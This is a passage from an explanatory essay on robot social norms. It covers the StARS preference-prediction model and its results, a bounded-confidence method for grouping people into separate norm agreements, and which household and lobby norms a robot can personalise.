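Here $\hat{y}_{u,i,a}$ is the predicted rating by person $u$ of action $a$ in scene $i$. The lists of numbers $p_u$, $q_i$ and $r_a$ describe the person, the scene and the action, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Another list, $h_i$, comes from the scene's features, such as how far away people are. The remaining terms are offsets, and $b_u$ is the offset for a person's tendency to rate everything high or low. Training adjusts all these numbers to fit the known ratings. Two people who have rated similar scenes alike end up with similar lists, so one's ratings help predict the other's.

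The researchers tested StARS on two datasets. MannersDB+ shows robots in simulated living rooms, where they might vacuum, mop, carry food or start a conversation. SocNav1 covers how suitably a robot moves around people. The researchers added StARS to five existing models for the first dataset and six for the second:

| | MannersDB+ | SocNav1 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 444 | 12 |
| Ratings | 9,238 | 9,280 |
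| Average ratings per annotator | 21 | 773 |
| Correlation with real ratings, scene only | 0.28–0.31 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Correlation with real ratings, with StARS | 0.53–0.57 | 0.92–0.94 |

Predictions improved for every model. In the living rooms, the scene alone explained at most about 10% of the variation in ratings, while the best model with StARS explained about a third. For navigation, the scene alone already explained over 80%, leaving little for differences between people to explain. This suggests the 12 annotators largely agreed on how a robot should move, while people in the larger dataset disagreed much more about household tasks.

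Some of StARS's improvement in accuracy may come from fitting people's response styles rather than their norms, because $b_u$ captures how generously someone rates in general. The published comparison tests models with all of StARS against models with none of it, so it doesn't show how much $b_u$ contributes.

The test also held back individual ratings rather than people, so StARS usually had other ratings by the same person to work from. Accuracy rose fastest with the first few ratings. This is encouraging for a household robot, but a robot in a lobby would have no ratings from a first-time visitor. StARS also predicts something closer to a personal preference than to a norm that people demand of each other, and the paper calls the task preference estimation.

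### Separate agreements between like-minded people

The separate agreements that Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues found fall between one shared norm set and a norm set for each person. In their method, each person has a confidence bound, which represents how far they are willing to move from their own answers. The method then works as follows:

1. It links any two people whose answers are closer together than both of their bounds.
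2. Each person's position moves a little towards those of the people they are linked to, with a pull back towards their own original answers that weakens over time.
3. The method updates the links, dropping any between people who are now too far apart and adding new ones between people who are close enough.
4. It repeats the last two steps until everyone in each linked group has the same position, which becomes that group's agreement.

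Narrower bounds produce more groups with less disagreement inside them:

| Data | Agreements | Average distance between members' original answers |
|---|---|---|
| 876 Dutch citizens | 1 | 2.47 |
| | 3 | 1.86 |
| | 8 | 0.84 |
| 36 European countries | 1 | 0.84 |
| | 2 | 0.52 |
| | 11 | 0.10 |

The narrowest bounds produced 45 groups in the Dutch data, one large and many small, often with a single member. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues preferred the version with eight groups, which gave nearly the same utilities and was easier to interpret. The eight groups disagreed sharply, with one ranking the proposal to turn the municipality into a sustainable energy provider for the whole country first and another ranking it last.

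People can end up further from their original answers than their bounds, because the update rule compares current positions and small compromises can add up. Suppose five people hold the positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each has a bound of 1.5. Each is linked to the next, and if all of them are equally sensitive to changes, they eventually agree on 2. The people who started at 0 and 4 have then moved by 2, which is more than their bound.

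The same thing could happen in the lobby, with each group as one participant and distance measured as before. A bound of 1.2 links A to B and B to C, but not A to C. All three would still reach one agreement through B, which would be the ordinary group-weighted mean. With a bound below 1.1, each group would keep its own norms, and the designer would still have three conflicting sets.

### One action in a shared space

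Keeping reports separate works only if the robot can act on them separately. The municipality could choose different energy policies for different areas, much as a robot can follow the local majority at each site. But a robot in one room performs one action at a time, and everyone there experiences it.

The *StARS* paper illustrates personal preferences with a robot serving food, which one user might consider appropriate and another unsafe around an animal or children. If both users are in the room, the robot must still decide whether to serve the food, however well it predicts their ratings. It needs an aggregation rule for the people present, even if it no longer needs one for the whole population.

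These conflicts would be common in the lobby. If people arrive independently and in proportion to the size of their groups, two people belong to the same group 40% of the time, but five people all belong to the same group only 5% of the time. At lunchtime, the robot could rarely follow just one group's norms.

### Which norms can vary from person to person

A norm can vary from person to person if the robot's action mainly affects one person, and if nobody else needs to know in advance what the robot will do. Some of the actions discussed so far meet these conditions better than others:

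| Norm | Can it vary by person? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Being honest or tactful about an outfit | Yes | The answer mainly affects the person who asked |
| Knocking before entering the bathroom | Usually | The privacy at stake belongs to the person inside |
| Using the purchase history without asking | By account | People who share an account share the data |
| Greeting people aloud | Partly | The robot can choose whom to greet, but others hear it |
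| Vacuuming or mopping | By time or room | Everyone in the room has the noise or the wet floor |
| Filming the lobby | By time at most | The camera records everyone in view |
| Keeping to one side of a hallway | No | People need to predict where the robot will go |
| Warning a guest about an allergy | No | The guest bears the risk, whatever the host prefers |

In the outfit scenario, the average ratings of American and Chinese respondents pointed to opposite answers, but the robot doesn't need a single norm if it can be honest with people who want honesty and tactful with everyone else. The hallway does need a single norm, because a rule about keeping right is useful only if people can rely on it.

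Personal norms also require the robot to identify each person it meets. To greet members of A and B but stay silent with C, the lobby robot has to recognise C's members. If it uses its camera, it films people who object to being filmed. Badges would avoid the camera, but they would show everyone in the lobby which group a person belongs to. A visitor without a badge would still get whatever norm the designer chose for strangers.
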